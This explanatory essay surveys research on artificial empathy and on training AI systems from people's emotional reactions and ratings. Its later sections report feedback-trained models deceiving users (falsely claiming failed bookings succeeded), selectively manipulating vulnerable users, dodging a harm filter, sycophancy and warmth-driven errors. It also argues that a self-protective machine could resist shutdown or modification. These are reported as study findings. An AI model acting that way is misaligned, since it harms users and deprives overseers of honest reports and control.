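Recognition may matter more in childhood. *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits* covers 46 studies that used faces, and only seven found no deficit. This fits Blair's account, because a child who misses other children's distress has fewer chances to learn from it. In one study of juvenile offenders, training in recognising sadness, fear and anger was followed by less serious offending. Recognition training may therefore help people who can already be moved by distress but often fail to notice it. By analogy,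 a better emotion detector might improve an AI system that already gives weight to distress, but it wouldn't make a system give weight to distress if it didn't already.

### When shared distress leads to escape

Even an agent that shares someone's distress may not help. The psychologist Daniel Batson distinguished personal distress, which is discomfort at seeing someone suffer, from empathic concern, which is a wish for that person to be better off. In his best-known experiments, people watched a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Those who mainly felt personal distress tended to leave if leaving was easy, while those who felt concern tended to help anyway. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, likewise notes that people overwhelmed by another's pain may try to ease their own discomfort instead of helping.

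The bank's employee has the same choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the caller's crying causes him 5 units of discomfort, sorting out her refund takes 3 units of effort and transferring the call takes 1. Both actions end his discomfort, so if he minds only that, he will transfer the call because it takes less effort. If he minds that she is upset, transferring the call doesn't help, because she is still upset when he can no longer hear her.

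A machine that cares only about the distress its microphone picks up has the same incentive as the employee to get rid of the caller. It could also game its emotion recogniser in the other ways that Hibbard's design allowed. Its designers would need to make its motive depend on its best estimate of how the caller is, both during the call and after it ends.

### The case for a vulnerable machine

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and colleagues argue that most work on artificial empathy takes the wrong approach. Researchers teach systems to recognise emotions and respond suitably. A sociopath can learn to do both without caring about anyone, so a system with only these abilities resembles a sociopath. They propose making the machine itself vulnerable and letting harm to others affect it as harm to itself.

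In 2019, Damasio and Kingson Man had outlined how to build such a machine. Its designers would pick internal variables to represent its "integrity" or "health", and the machine would act to keep them within a safe range, as a body does with its temperature. This self-regulation is called homeostasis. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

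The best argument for giving an agent a motive to care about distress is that rules and instructions can't cover everything. Jonas Kaplan, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, told Crable that a model flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated can also do harmful things nobody anticipated. A motive would still apply in those cases. Roshni Lulla, whom Kaplan advises, found that chatbots readily adopted antisocial personalities when prompted to, but very prosocial prompts left them more neutral than empathetic.

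The comparison with sociopaths has limits. Nerantzi accepts that AI systems and psychopaths both lack moral emotions, but points out that psychopaths are conscious and can in principle feel such emotions, while there isn't sufficient evidence that AI systems feel anything. Their goals also differ, because a con man wants the caller's money for himself, while the bank's software has no self-interest and will exploit her only if that serves the goal its designers gave it, such as paying fewer refunds. Correcting that goal might be simpler than giving the software feelings.

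Vulnerability could also make matters worse, because a machine that protects its own integrity has a reason to resist being switched off or modified that it might otherwise lack. If its needs conflict with the caller's, how well it protects her depends on how much weight it gives her distress relative to its own. An agent also doesn't need to be vulnerable to give weight to someone else's feelings. Hibbard's design, for example, put other people's happiness directly into the reward.

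Building a machine that can suffer also raises an ethical problem. If the machine's "health" is only a number it tries to keep in range, there may be nothing wrong with lowering it, but then the machine feels nothing and the original complaint about sociopaths still applies. If it does feel something, its designers have created a being that suffers whenever its users do. A bank might run thousands of copies, each listening to upset customers all day. Proponents would have to show that the benefit to people justifies this suffering, and that a machine without feelings couldn't do the same job.

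### Two agents and one supply of food

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested part of the idea in simulation. They drew on experiments with capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh with a neighbour who has none. In the simplest version, one agent (the owner) controls the food and its partner can only wait. Each is either fed or hungry, and a fed agent that doesn't eat has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step. The owner can eat, which makes it fed, or pass the food, which makes its partner fed. The simulation restarts if either stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

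The owner tries to reduce its drive, $D$, which measures how far it is from the state it needs. Its reward is proportional to the fall in drive from one step to the next:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant. Being fed has a drive of 0.05 and being hungry a drive of 3.00. (These are $-\ln 0.95$ and $-\ln 0.05$, where 0.95 and 0.05 express how desirable each state is.) An owner with affective empathy also counts half of its partner's drive:

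$$D = D_{\text{owner}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Suppose the owner is fed and its partner is hungry. If the owner eats, it stays fed and its partner stays hungry. If it passes the food, its partner is fed, but the owner may become hungry, so the owner's expected drive is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 3.00 \approx 0.35$.

| Owner's action | Owner's expected drive | Partner's drive | Total without coupling | Total with coupling |
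|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

A lower total is better, so an uncoupled owner eats and a coupled one passes. Knowing that its partner is hungry makes no difference to the uncoupled owner, because the partner's drive doesn't enter its total. The weight could be below 0.5 in this step, since passing gives the coupled owner a lower total at any weight above 0.1, which is the owner's risk of going hungry. If both agents are hungry, even the coupled owner eats first, because its own drive counts twice as much as its partner's.

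Yoshida and Man trained owners under four conditions, with 20 runs of each: no empathy, cognitive empathy (the owner could observe the partner's state), affective empathy (the owner had the coupled drive but could not observe the partner's state), and both. Only owners with the coupled drive learned to keep both agents fed. Those that couldn't observe the partner's state passed food very often, which kept the partner supplied but was wasteful. Owners with both kinds of empathy were more likely to pass food when the partner was hungry.

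When the agents could move, again only the coupled ones learned to help. In one version, both roamed a two-dimensional field, and either could have an accident that left it immobile until the other fed it. Even a selfish agent therefore had a reason to keep the other alive, but a weak one, because an agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps.

### Reading the partner's expression

In those simulations, the software gave the owner its partner's true state. Yoshida and Man then made the owner infer it from an "emotional expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from the partner's energy. The owner had the same network, so it could observe its own energy and expression together. It used these observations to train a decoder to convert expressions back into energy, then applied the decoder to its partner's expressions.

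The researchers tried this in a grid world with five positions in a row. The owner had to fetch food from one end and carry it to the partner at the other. The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average.

| What the owner had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Saw the partner's decoded state | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
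| Coupled drive, saw the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupled drive, saw the decoded state | 2,812 | 1,182 |

An agent in this world that starts at its ideal energy level and never eats runs out of energy after about 333 steps, so survival of about 350 steps suggests that the observing owners gave their partners almost no food. Coupling made a very large difference. It is less certain that observing the partner as well adds anything, because the 95% confidence intervals for 2,147 (±558) and 2,812 (±368) overlap.

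Even when untrained decoders converted expressions into essentially arbitrary numbers, coupled owners kept their partners alive far longer than uncoupled ones did. Yoshida and Man had not expected this and say it needs more study. Feeding the partner may have changed its expression in a way that sometimes happened to lower the arbitrary number. If so, some of these owners' help did not depend on reading distress accurately, and a different arbitrary number might have rewarded neglect.

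### What the simulation leaves out

The decoder works because both agents express the same state in exactly the same way. The evidence on actors, cultures and individual speakers shows that people express the same state differently, and a machine's inner states would resemble a person's less than another person's would. A machine's own battery level would therefore be little help in interpreting the caller's "That's fine."

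The owner also can't change its partner's expression except by feeding it. It can't paint a smile on its partner or block its own view, and it can't escape as Batson's participants could, because its partner's drive counts wherever the owner goes. Helping is therefore the only way to relieve the partner's share of the drive, but a capable machine in the real world would have other ways.

It is almost guaranteed by construction that coupled agents help, because the researchers put the partner's welfare into the reward. The observing agents' failure is more informative, since it shows that an agent can have accurate information about another's need and not use it. Neither result tests whether vulnerability is necessary for helping. To test that, Yoshida and Man would have needed an agent with no needs of its own, rewarded only for reducing its partner's drive. The agent's own energy was useful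 in one respect, because it provided the examples the decoder learned from.

### Predicting others without valuing them

Albarracin and colleagues separated prediction from concern in another setting, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. They built their agents with active inference, a framework in which agents choose actions by minimising a quantity called expected free energy. The part of it that matters here amounts to maximising a weighted payoff:

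$$V = (1-\lambda)\times\text{own payoff} + \lambda\times\text{other's payoff}$$

The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, for a selfish agent, to 1, for one that values only the other's payoff. The researchers gave some agents a module that learns to predict the other's behaviour. In games of 100 rounds, pairs of selfish agents never cooperated with each other, with or without the module. When both agents had the module and a weight of 0.6, they both cooperated in 95% of rounds.

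Here too the design largely determines the result, so it supports Yoshida and Man less than it appears to. The agents in this comparison considered only the current round, in which a selfish agent earns more by defecting whatever the other agent does, so no prediction could have changed its choice.

A selfish agent that planned further ahead could have a reason to cooperate. If its partner plays "tit for tat", copying the agent's previous move, and both have just cooperated, then cooperating and then defecting earns $3 + 5 = 8$ points over the next two rounds, while defecting twice earns $5 + 1 = 6$. An agent that recalculates every round would keep postponing the defection and so continue to cooperate. Albarracin and colleagues found a similar effect in agents with a modest weight of 0.3. With a tit-for-tat partner, these agents cooperated in 47% of rounds when they considered one round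 and 95% when they considered two.

So prediction can produce good behaviour when the other party can reward it or retaliate. It gives little protection to people who can do neither, such as a customer whose complaints the bank can safely ignore. The partner in the food-sharing game was in the same position because it could take no actions.

Concern can also leave an agent open to exploitation. An agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 0.6, and whose partner is certain to defect, values cooperating at $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ and defecting at $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1$, so it cooperates. In the simulations it predicted the defections almost perfectly and went on cooperating, earning nothing while its partner earned 5 points a round. A bank whose software cared this much would be easy to defraud by faking distress. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting the weight fall when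 the other agent shows no concern in return. That would protect the agent, but it could also make the software less kind to a frightened or confused customer who is rude to it.

### Maternal and social instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts". He expects these systems to become more intelligent than people, and he could find only one example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. He said he didn't know how to do this technically. Hibbard had also wanted machines to love people as a mother does, but Hinton puts more emphasis on the power a mother's love gives her baby.

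Mothers often overrule their babies and favour their own children over other people's, so the comparison between AI systems and mothers is imperfect, though appealing. An adult who asks a bank's software for help with a refund may not want it to decide what is good for her.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is working on the technical question that Hinton left open. He is studying how the human brain produces social instincts, so that developers of brain-like AI could copy the useful ones. He suggests that the brain learns to predict its own bodily reactions from its thoughts, and that some of the same predictions occur when a person thinks about someone else's feelings. This mechanism resembles the decoder that Yoshida and Man's agents trained on themselves, but is more elaborate.

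Byrnes also thinks that the circuits behind compassion for a friend can produce pleasure at an enemy's pain. In the simulations, that would correspond to a negative weight on the other agent's welfare, which simple tests might not reveal. When Albarracin and colleagues gave agents a negative weight, pairs of them defected together in every round, while purely selfish pairs did so in 99.9% of rounds. A spiteful machine could look identical to an indifferent one until it had a chance to do harm while losing little itself.

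Wyrick looked for the beginnings of empathy inside small neural networks trained on a cooperative game called Frog and Toad. The networks learned from labelled examples rather than from rewards. Some units responded in similar ways to an agent's own distress and to another's, somewhat like the mirror neurons that respond both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same. But the networks also contained a circuit for self-preservation. A shared representation of distress could support helping, but it doesn't determine whether an agent helps when helping conflicts with self-preservation.

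### Harm with nobody in view

All these motives need someone to respond to. If a machine estimates other people's drives from their expressions, its total drive is

$$D = D_{\text{own}} + w\sum_{j \in \text{observed}} \tilde{D}_j$$

where $\tilde{D}_j$ is its estimate for person $j$ and $w$ is the weight it gives her. Anyone it doesn't observe contributes nothing. Suppose the bank's software can pay the crying caller today by delaying 500 other customers' payments until tomorrow. Her distress counts, and theirs doesn't unless they ring up.

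Blair's account offers a partial answer, because people come to dislike the thought of harmful acts as well as the sight of victims. A machine that had seen many people upset by late payments might learn to avoid causing them, even when no customer is on the phone. But it would have no such aversion to a kind of harm whose victims it had never seen, or whose victims never learn what caused it. Similarly, Blair and colleagues report that people who believe an act has no victim treat it as a mere breach of convention. To protect the other 500 customers, the bank would have to tell its software that they exist and that their payments matter.

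## Training systems on people's emotional reactions

In Yoshida and Man's simulation, a formula produced the expressions that the agents learned from. Other researchers have trained systems on the reactions of real people, roughly as Hibbard had in mind. A person watches the system act, a model turns the person's reaction into a score, and the system learns to do what scores well. This has had modest success on small tasks such as drawing a cat or steering a toy taxi. Chatbot developers do something similar on a much larger scale, but they train on whether users approve of an answer rather than on what users feel.

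### Which action caused the frown?

Suppose the bank's software apologises, quotes a rule and offers a voucher, and then the caller frowns. The software has to work out which of the three she disliked.

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone met this problem with TAMER, a method for people who train an agent by pressing buttons for "good" and "bad". TAMER spreads each score over the agent's recent actions, according to how long people usually take to respond. The action $k$ steps back gets the share

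$$c_k = \int_{k}^{k+1} f(x)\,dx$$

where $f$ describes how likely each delay is. Say that 20% of reactions come within one second, 50% in the next second and 30% in the one after. A frown worth −1 then counts −0.2 against the latest action, −0.5 against the one before and −0.3 against the one before that. Over many frowns, the action people really dislike collects the most blame. But if the software always quotes the rule just before offering the voucher, no number of frowns will separate the two.

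People also react to events before they happen. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. The early reactions presumably occurred because observers could see the event coming. A rule that links reactions only to earlier actions would link an early wince to the wrong action.

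### Teaching Mario with a smile

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam spent up to 15 minutes using TAMER to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros. The 561 participants were aged 6 to 72, and 498 of them provided usable data. Participants pressed one key to reward the agent and another to punish it. The researchers also filmed their faces and told about half of them that their expressions would help to train the agent, although only the key presses did.

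The researchers then trained a neural network to classify each key press as a reward or a punishment from the two seconds of video around it. They tested it on people who weren't in the training data. It was right 66% of the time for visitors who had only been told about the keys, and 78% for those who had been told to use their faces and were also competing with friends or relatives. Guessing would be right about half the time. People exaggerated their expressions when they thought their faces mattered, so the network was least accurate on the most natural faces.

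To test whether an agent could learn from faces alone, the researchers replayed the recorded sessions and replaced each key press with the network's guess. In three of the four groups, the agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the group with the most readable faces, they scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the correct answer every time. Finishing a level is worth 100 points, so even the agents trained on correct answers played poorly. This was partly because many visitors went on to teach the agent things that earn no points, such as picking up mushrooms.

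The replay was also easier than live training in one way, because the network processed a face only when the visitor pressed a key and so never had to detect whether someone was reacting to the game. But the visitors had been watching an agent that learned from their key presses, so they couldn't correct the mistakes of one that learned from their faces.

### A taxi and its investors

Cui and colleagues tested an agent on live reactions. They first recorded 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. Each viewer began with $12 and paid $4 to lease the taxi for a session. They earned $6 for each passenger, and lost $1 each time the taxi hit a roadblock and $5 each time it hit a parked car. The viewers knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but nobody asked them to teach the taxi.

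From a few seconds of facial action units and head movements, a neural network learned to estimate which of the three payoffs had just occurred. A new taxi could then use these estimates to learn which objects were valuable. It started with six possible ways of matching the payoffs to the objects, all equally likely, and updated them after each event:

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m)$$

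Here $m$ is one way of matching them, $q$ is the event and $x$ is the viewer's reaction. In an invented example, the taxi picks up a passenger, and the network assigns a 50% probability that the viewer's face means +6, 30% that it means −1 and 20% that it means −5. The probability that passengers are the valuable objects then rises from 33% to 50%. A second identical reaction raises it to 66%.

Weak readings can therefore add up to a fairly confident conclusion if their errors are independent. But if a viewer habitually smiles when the taxi crashes, each crash will strengthen the wrong conclusion.

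In the live test, ten new people each watched one session. Nine of the taxis earned more than a taxi that drove at random. Seven ended up favouring payoffs that lead to the best driving, which would happen about a third of the time by guessing. These results are encouraging, but the test was informal. It took place during the pandemic, with unpaid friends of the researchers watching at home. The taxi could also already reach an object, so it had to learn only which kind to look for.

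The same network also ranked eight performances of a different task, a robot arm sorting rubbish for recycling, using only the faces of fourteen of the original viewers. Pooled across viewers, the rank correlation with the correct order was 0.70. People's reactions to success and failure may therefore carry over between tasks, although the network had already been trained on these viewers' faces.

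### Smiling at something else

Smiles were common among the taxi viewers but were a poor indicator of whether something good or bad had happened. Frowning eyebrows and nods were better indicators.

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) had a similar problem in *Learning via social awareness*, when they used people's facial expressions to improve a drawing program. The program turns a list of 128 numbers into a sketch of a cat, a crab or a rhinoceros. They showed 334 sketches to 28 people and measured their expressions by webcam. One network learned to predict the expressions from the 128 numbers, and another learned to adjust the numbers so that the predicted expressions showed more amusement and contentment, and less sadness and concentration.

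Some people smiled at the idea of a computer drawing or at their own face on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. Even so, in a blind comparison, people preferred the retrained program's sketches to the original's 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770).

A likely reason is that people's smiles at their own faces have nothing to do with the sketch, so they add noise without favouring any kind of drawing. Reactions to something the system controls can favour particular outputs. The retrained program seems to have learned that people smile more at cats with large, smiling faces. That is charming in a drawing, but a bank's software trained this way could learn that customers smile more at jokes than at refunds.

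Jaques and colleagues suggested that an agent motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. Their experiment can't test this, because a program that only draws has no way to harm its viewers.

### The cheerful chatbot

A chatbot has more options, since it can change the subject, flatter or keep asking questions. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot responses. They tried several rewards, including the sentiment of the user's words, the length of the conversation and the number of times the user typed "ha".

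When the researchers combined the rewards and let a bot pursue them freely, it asked a question every turn and rambled to the maximum length in barely grammatical sentences. (One of the rewards was for asking questions.) To prevent this, they penalised the bot for straying from the language model it started as:

$$\max_{q}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r]}{c} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $p$ is the original model and $q$ is the new one. The second term measures how much the two models' word choices differ, and $c$ sets its weight relative to the reward. Developers still use such penalties to train language models. The penalised bots wrote more normal sentences, but became noticeably more polite, supportive and cheerful.

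Among bots trained on a single reward, the one trained on sentiment got the best ratings from people who chatted with it, averaging 15.4 out of 35. The bot trained on users' explicit votes got 13.0, perhaps because people rarely voted. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. Training drew more positive reactions from users than the original model had, but didn't improve their ratings of the bot's quality. The researchers conclude that their rewards don't fully capture what makes a good conversation.

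A sample from *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) suggests how training on people's emotional reactions can go wrong. In a conversation about where someone grew up, a model trained only on the sentiment of people's words replied, "Great! It was nice talking to you!" The reply is pleasant but ends the conversation for no reason.

### Using faces to divide the credit

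A follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), gives emotion recognition a more limited job. It uses 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, which lasted about half an hour on average. Afterwards, each person reported how positive or negative they had felt. A language model receives this score and the transcript, along with descriptions of the listener's pitch, gaze, smiles and apparent emotions. It then divides the score among the speaker's remarks so that

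$$\sum_{t} r_t = R$$

where $R$ is the reported feeling and $r_t$ is the credit for remark $t$. If the score is 2, for example, it might give a joke 1.5, a kind question 1 and an interruption −0.5. A second model learns to predict these credits from the text alone, and the researchers use it to train a chatbot. They report that people rated the resulting conversations better than those from earlier methods, although they ran each training procedure only once.

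This design is safer than rewarding every smile. If the software misreads a polite smile as delight, it may credit the wrong remark, but it can't make an unpleasant conversation count as a pleasant one. However, nobody asked the listeners which remarks had affected them, so the division of credit is hard to check. The recordings also show how people respond to each other, and people may respond differently to a machine.

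### Eyes, mice and brainwaves

Some newer systems use involuntary reactions that aren't emotions. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), 59 online workers asked language models 1,336 questions while the researchers recorded their mouse movements and used webcams to track where they looked. With these signals, a model predicted people's preferences with 64% accuracy, up from 55% without them. When the researchers used its predictions to train eight language models, the answers improved nearly three times as much as they did with text alone.

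A lack of reaction is hard to interpret in such data, because the user may have disliked the answer or just closed the window. Users who react may also differ from those who don't. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes a statistical correction for both problems.

Roboticists have tried using EEG as feedback for training robots. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that this response is appealing because it is automatic and people can provide it without stopping what they are doing. But many earlier systems had to be calibrated for each user, which makes them hard to use widely.

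*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) trained a robot arm to reach a target among obstacles. Adding a score from an observer's error-related brain signals to the ordinary reward for success made the arm learn faster. Keeping the ordinary reward is sensible, because the robot still has to reach the target however the observer's brain responds. But a response to a perceived mistake isn't the same as displeasure, since someone watching a rival's robot might be pleased to see it fail.

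All of these signals are easy to collect without people's knowledge. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could use their method to make advertising or political messages more persuasive. People who know their reactions are being collected could also exploit the method by faking them.

### From feelings to thumbs

Most chatbots can't see their users, so developers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead. These measure approval rather than emotion. Someone may approve of an answer that upset her, or enjoy one and not rate it. But people often approve of an answer or smile at it before they know whether it was any good, so both reactions can be misleading in similar ways.

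Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied these failures in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from other language models playing users. In each round, they collected conversations, labelled the best and worst with thumbs up or down, and retrained the model on them.

The model behaved almost entirely well at the start. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent, and agreeing with extreme political views. In another task, it had to book tickets with a tool that didn't work. Users disliked hearing about the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

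Few real people would reward such answers, so the researchers reran the therapy conversations with a group of users in which only 2% approved of harmful encouragement and the rest gave sensible ratings. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and behave properly with everyone else. It could tell them apart because the text introducing each user described their character, for example as dependent on the chatbot or able to make their own decisions. The result held even when the text didn't say that the 2% were gullible.

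Some invented approval rates show why training favours this:

| How the model behaves | Approval, ordinary users (98%) | Approval, vulnerable users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well with everyone | 90% | 30% | 88.8% |
| Harmfully with everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Harmfully with vulnerable users only | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

Targeting raises average approval by only 1.2 percentage points, which a company would probably take for a slight improvement. Software that also analysed faces and voices could give the model more clues about who is vulnerable.

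### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour barely diminished. The model nevertheless scored better on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests), which made it look safer than it was. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores on those tests were indistinguishable from the original's.

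The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model being trained from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. This behaviour was harder for the filter to identify as harmful.

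When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, but developers still can't treat a model's talk of wellbeing as evidence of concern for the user.

The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. In one task, simulated users who took harmful advice always had a good experience afterwards, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The study is convincing evidence that this kind of training can teach a system to find and exploit a few vulnerable people, but it can't show how often this happens in commercial products.

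### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

A few months later, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

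The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The results of its automated tests had looked good, and users in a trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it used to approve releases were specifically for sycophancy.

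OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The model in Williams and colleagues' simulation targeted vulnerable users, but OpenAI didn't report that its own model did. In both cases, the model did well on the approval its developers measured, and finding the problem took a different kind of check.

### Asking again in a month

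The obvious remedy is to reward a system for how people are doing later, but none of these experiments did so. The longest delay was until a survey after a half-hour conversation. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding their model over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase much. The failures of rewarding momentary approval therefore don't show whether rewarding lasting wellbeing would work.

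Such a reward would make the delay problem far worse. Someone who sends a chatbot 20 messages a day will have received 600 replies after a month, and the developer would have to divide the credit or blame for a single report of her wellbeing among all of them. Her report would also reflect her health, her job and her friends. If the unhappiest users had stopped using the chatbot by then, the developer would have to survey them too. Otherwise, the system could raise its score by driving them away.

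Using later wellbeing to choose between finished models would be more practical. A company could randomly assign users to two versions and ask them a month later how they are. If one version improved wellbeing by a twentieth of a standard deviation more than the other, the company would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is a small number for a popular chatbot, but the company would have to delay the release by a month, even if users already liked the new version.

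## What happens when language models respond warmly to emotion

Many developers train their chatbots to sound warm. Suppose the bank's customer types, "I'm feeling really low. You have to refund me within 24 hours, don't you?" The bank doesn't have to. A good reply would be kind about her mood and correct her about the refund, but a model trained to sound warm may be less likely to correct her.

### Five models trained to be warmer

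Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, April 2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

To check that this worked, they used a measure based on GPT-2, an old language model. The measure compares how likely GPT-2 is to produce a reply after words such as "My friend said" and after words such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

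The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rate was higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The overall increase was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of these averages. It may refer to particular models and conditions.)

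*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), describes a user who thinks Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945 and asks whether he did. The original model answers no and explains that Hitler killed himself in Berlin. The warm model calls the idea an intriguing piece of history, adds that many people believe it, and claims that declassified documents support it.

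### Sadness and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues also changed each question by adding a sentence such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", a false belief about the answer, or both. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was than the original models'.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
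| Deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Sadness widened the gap by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. A false belief also widened it, but adding an emotion to the false belief made only about one point of further difference. The last row combines sadness, anger and happiness, so it may hide a larger effect of sadness. (The figures also come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little.)

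The users in the study stated their feelings outright, and the training changed how the models replied. The results suggest that a model can respond to sadness in a way that leaves the person worse informed. They don't suggest that better emotion recognition makes a model less accurate, because the study did not test how well the models recognise emotion.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the training data. But the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often. The extra errors therefore don't come from a general loss of ability or from weaker safeguards. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the overall effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

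In the most important control, "cold" fine-tuning, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. This makes it unlikely that the choice of conversations, or fine-tuning itself, caused the warm models' errors.

The control isn't perfect. A cold style is also more direct, which could improve accuracy and hide some damage from the training. The researchers also had to train the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one, so it had less opportunity to get worse. (The other two models had identical settings in both versions.)

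GPT-4o may also have softened some corrections when it rewrote the replies, despite its instructions, and the researchers checked only 50 of the rewrites against the originals. If it did soften corrections, the models partly learned to hedge from their training examples. A company that made its training data the same way would have the same problem, but could fix it by checking the data more carefully.

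Simply telling a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated a false belief.

### Is warmth the cause?

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that Ibrahim and colleagues had left out, models trained on the original ChatGPT replies with no change of tone. The researchers also trained models on warm versions of the replies and on versions whose tone depended on the topic. They used 15,870 conversations and three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the changes averaged over the three models.

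| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone depends on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 points | −5.7 points | −5.0 points |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −7.0 points | −6.7 points | −8.0 points |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 points | −5.3 points | −4.3 points |
| Counselling score (average before training: 3.66) | −0.50 | +0.60 | −0.38 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop came from the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not from warmth.

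This is a serious challenge, but the two studies may both be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues trained on almost ten times as many conversations as the earlier study, and at least two of their models were small. In the earlier study, only the smallest model lost general knowledge, and the control with cold replies didn't include that model. Heavy training may damage small models whatever the tone, and warmth may matter more in larger models with lighter training. Training the larger models on the original replies would help to settle this.

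The reply also provides little evidence on whether warmth increases sycophancy. Before any training, its three models resisted the user's opinion in only about 4–6% of cases on the sycophancy test, so they had little room to become more sycophantic.

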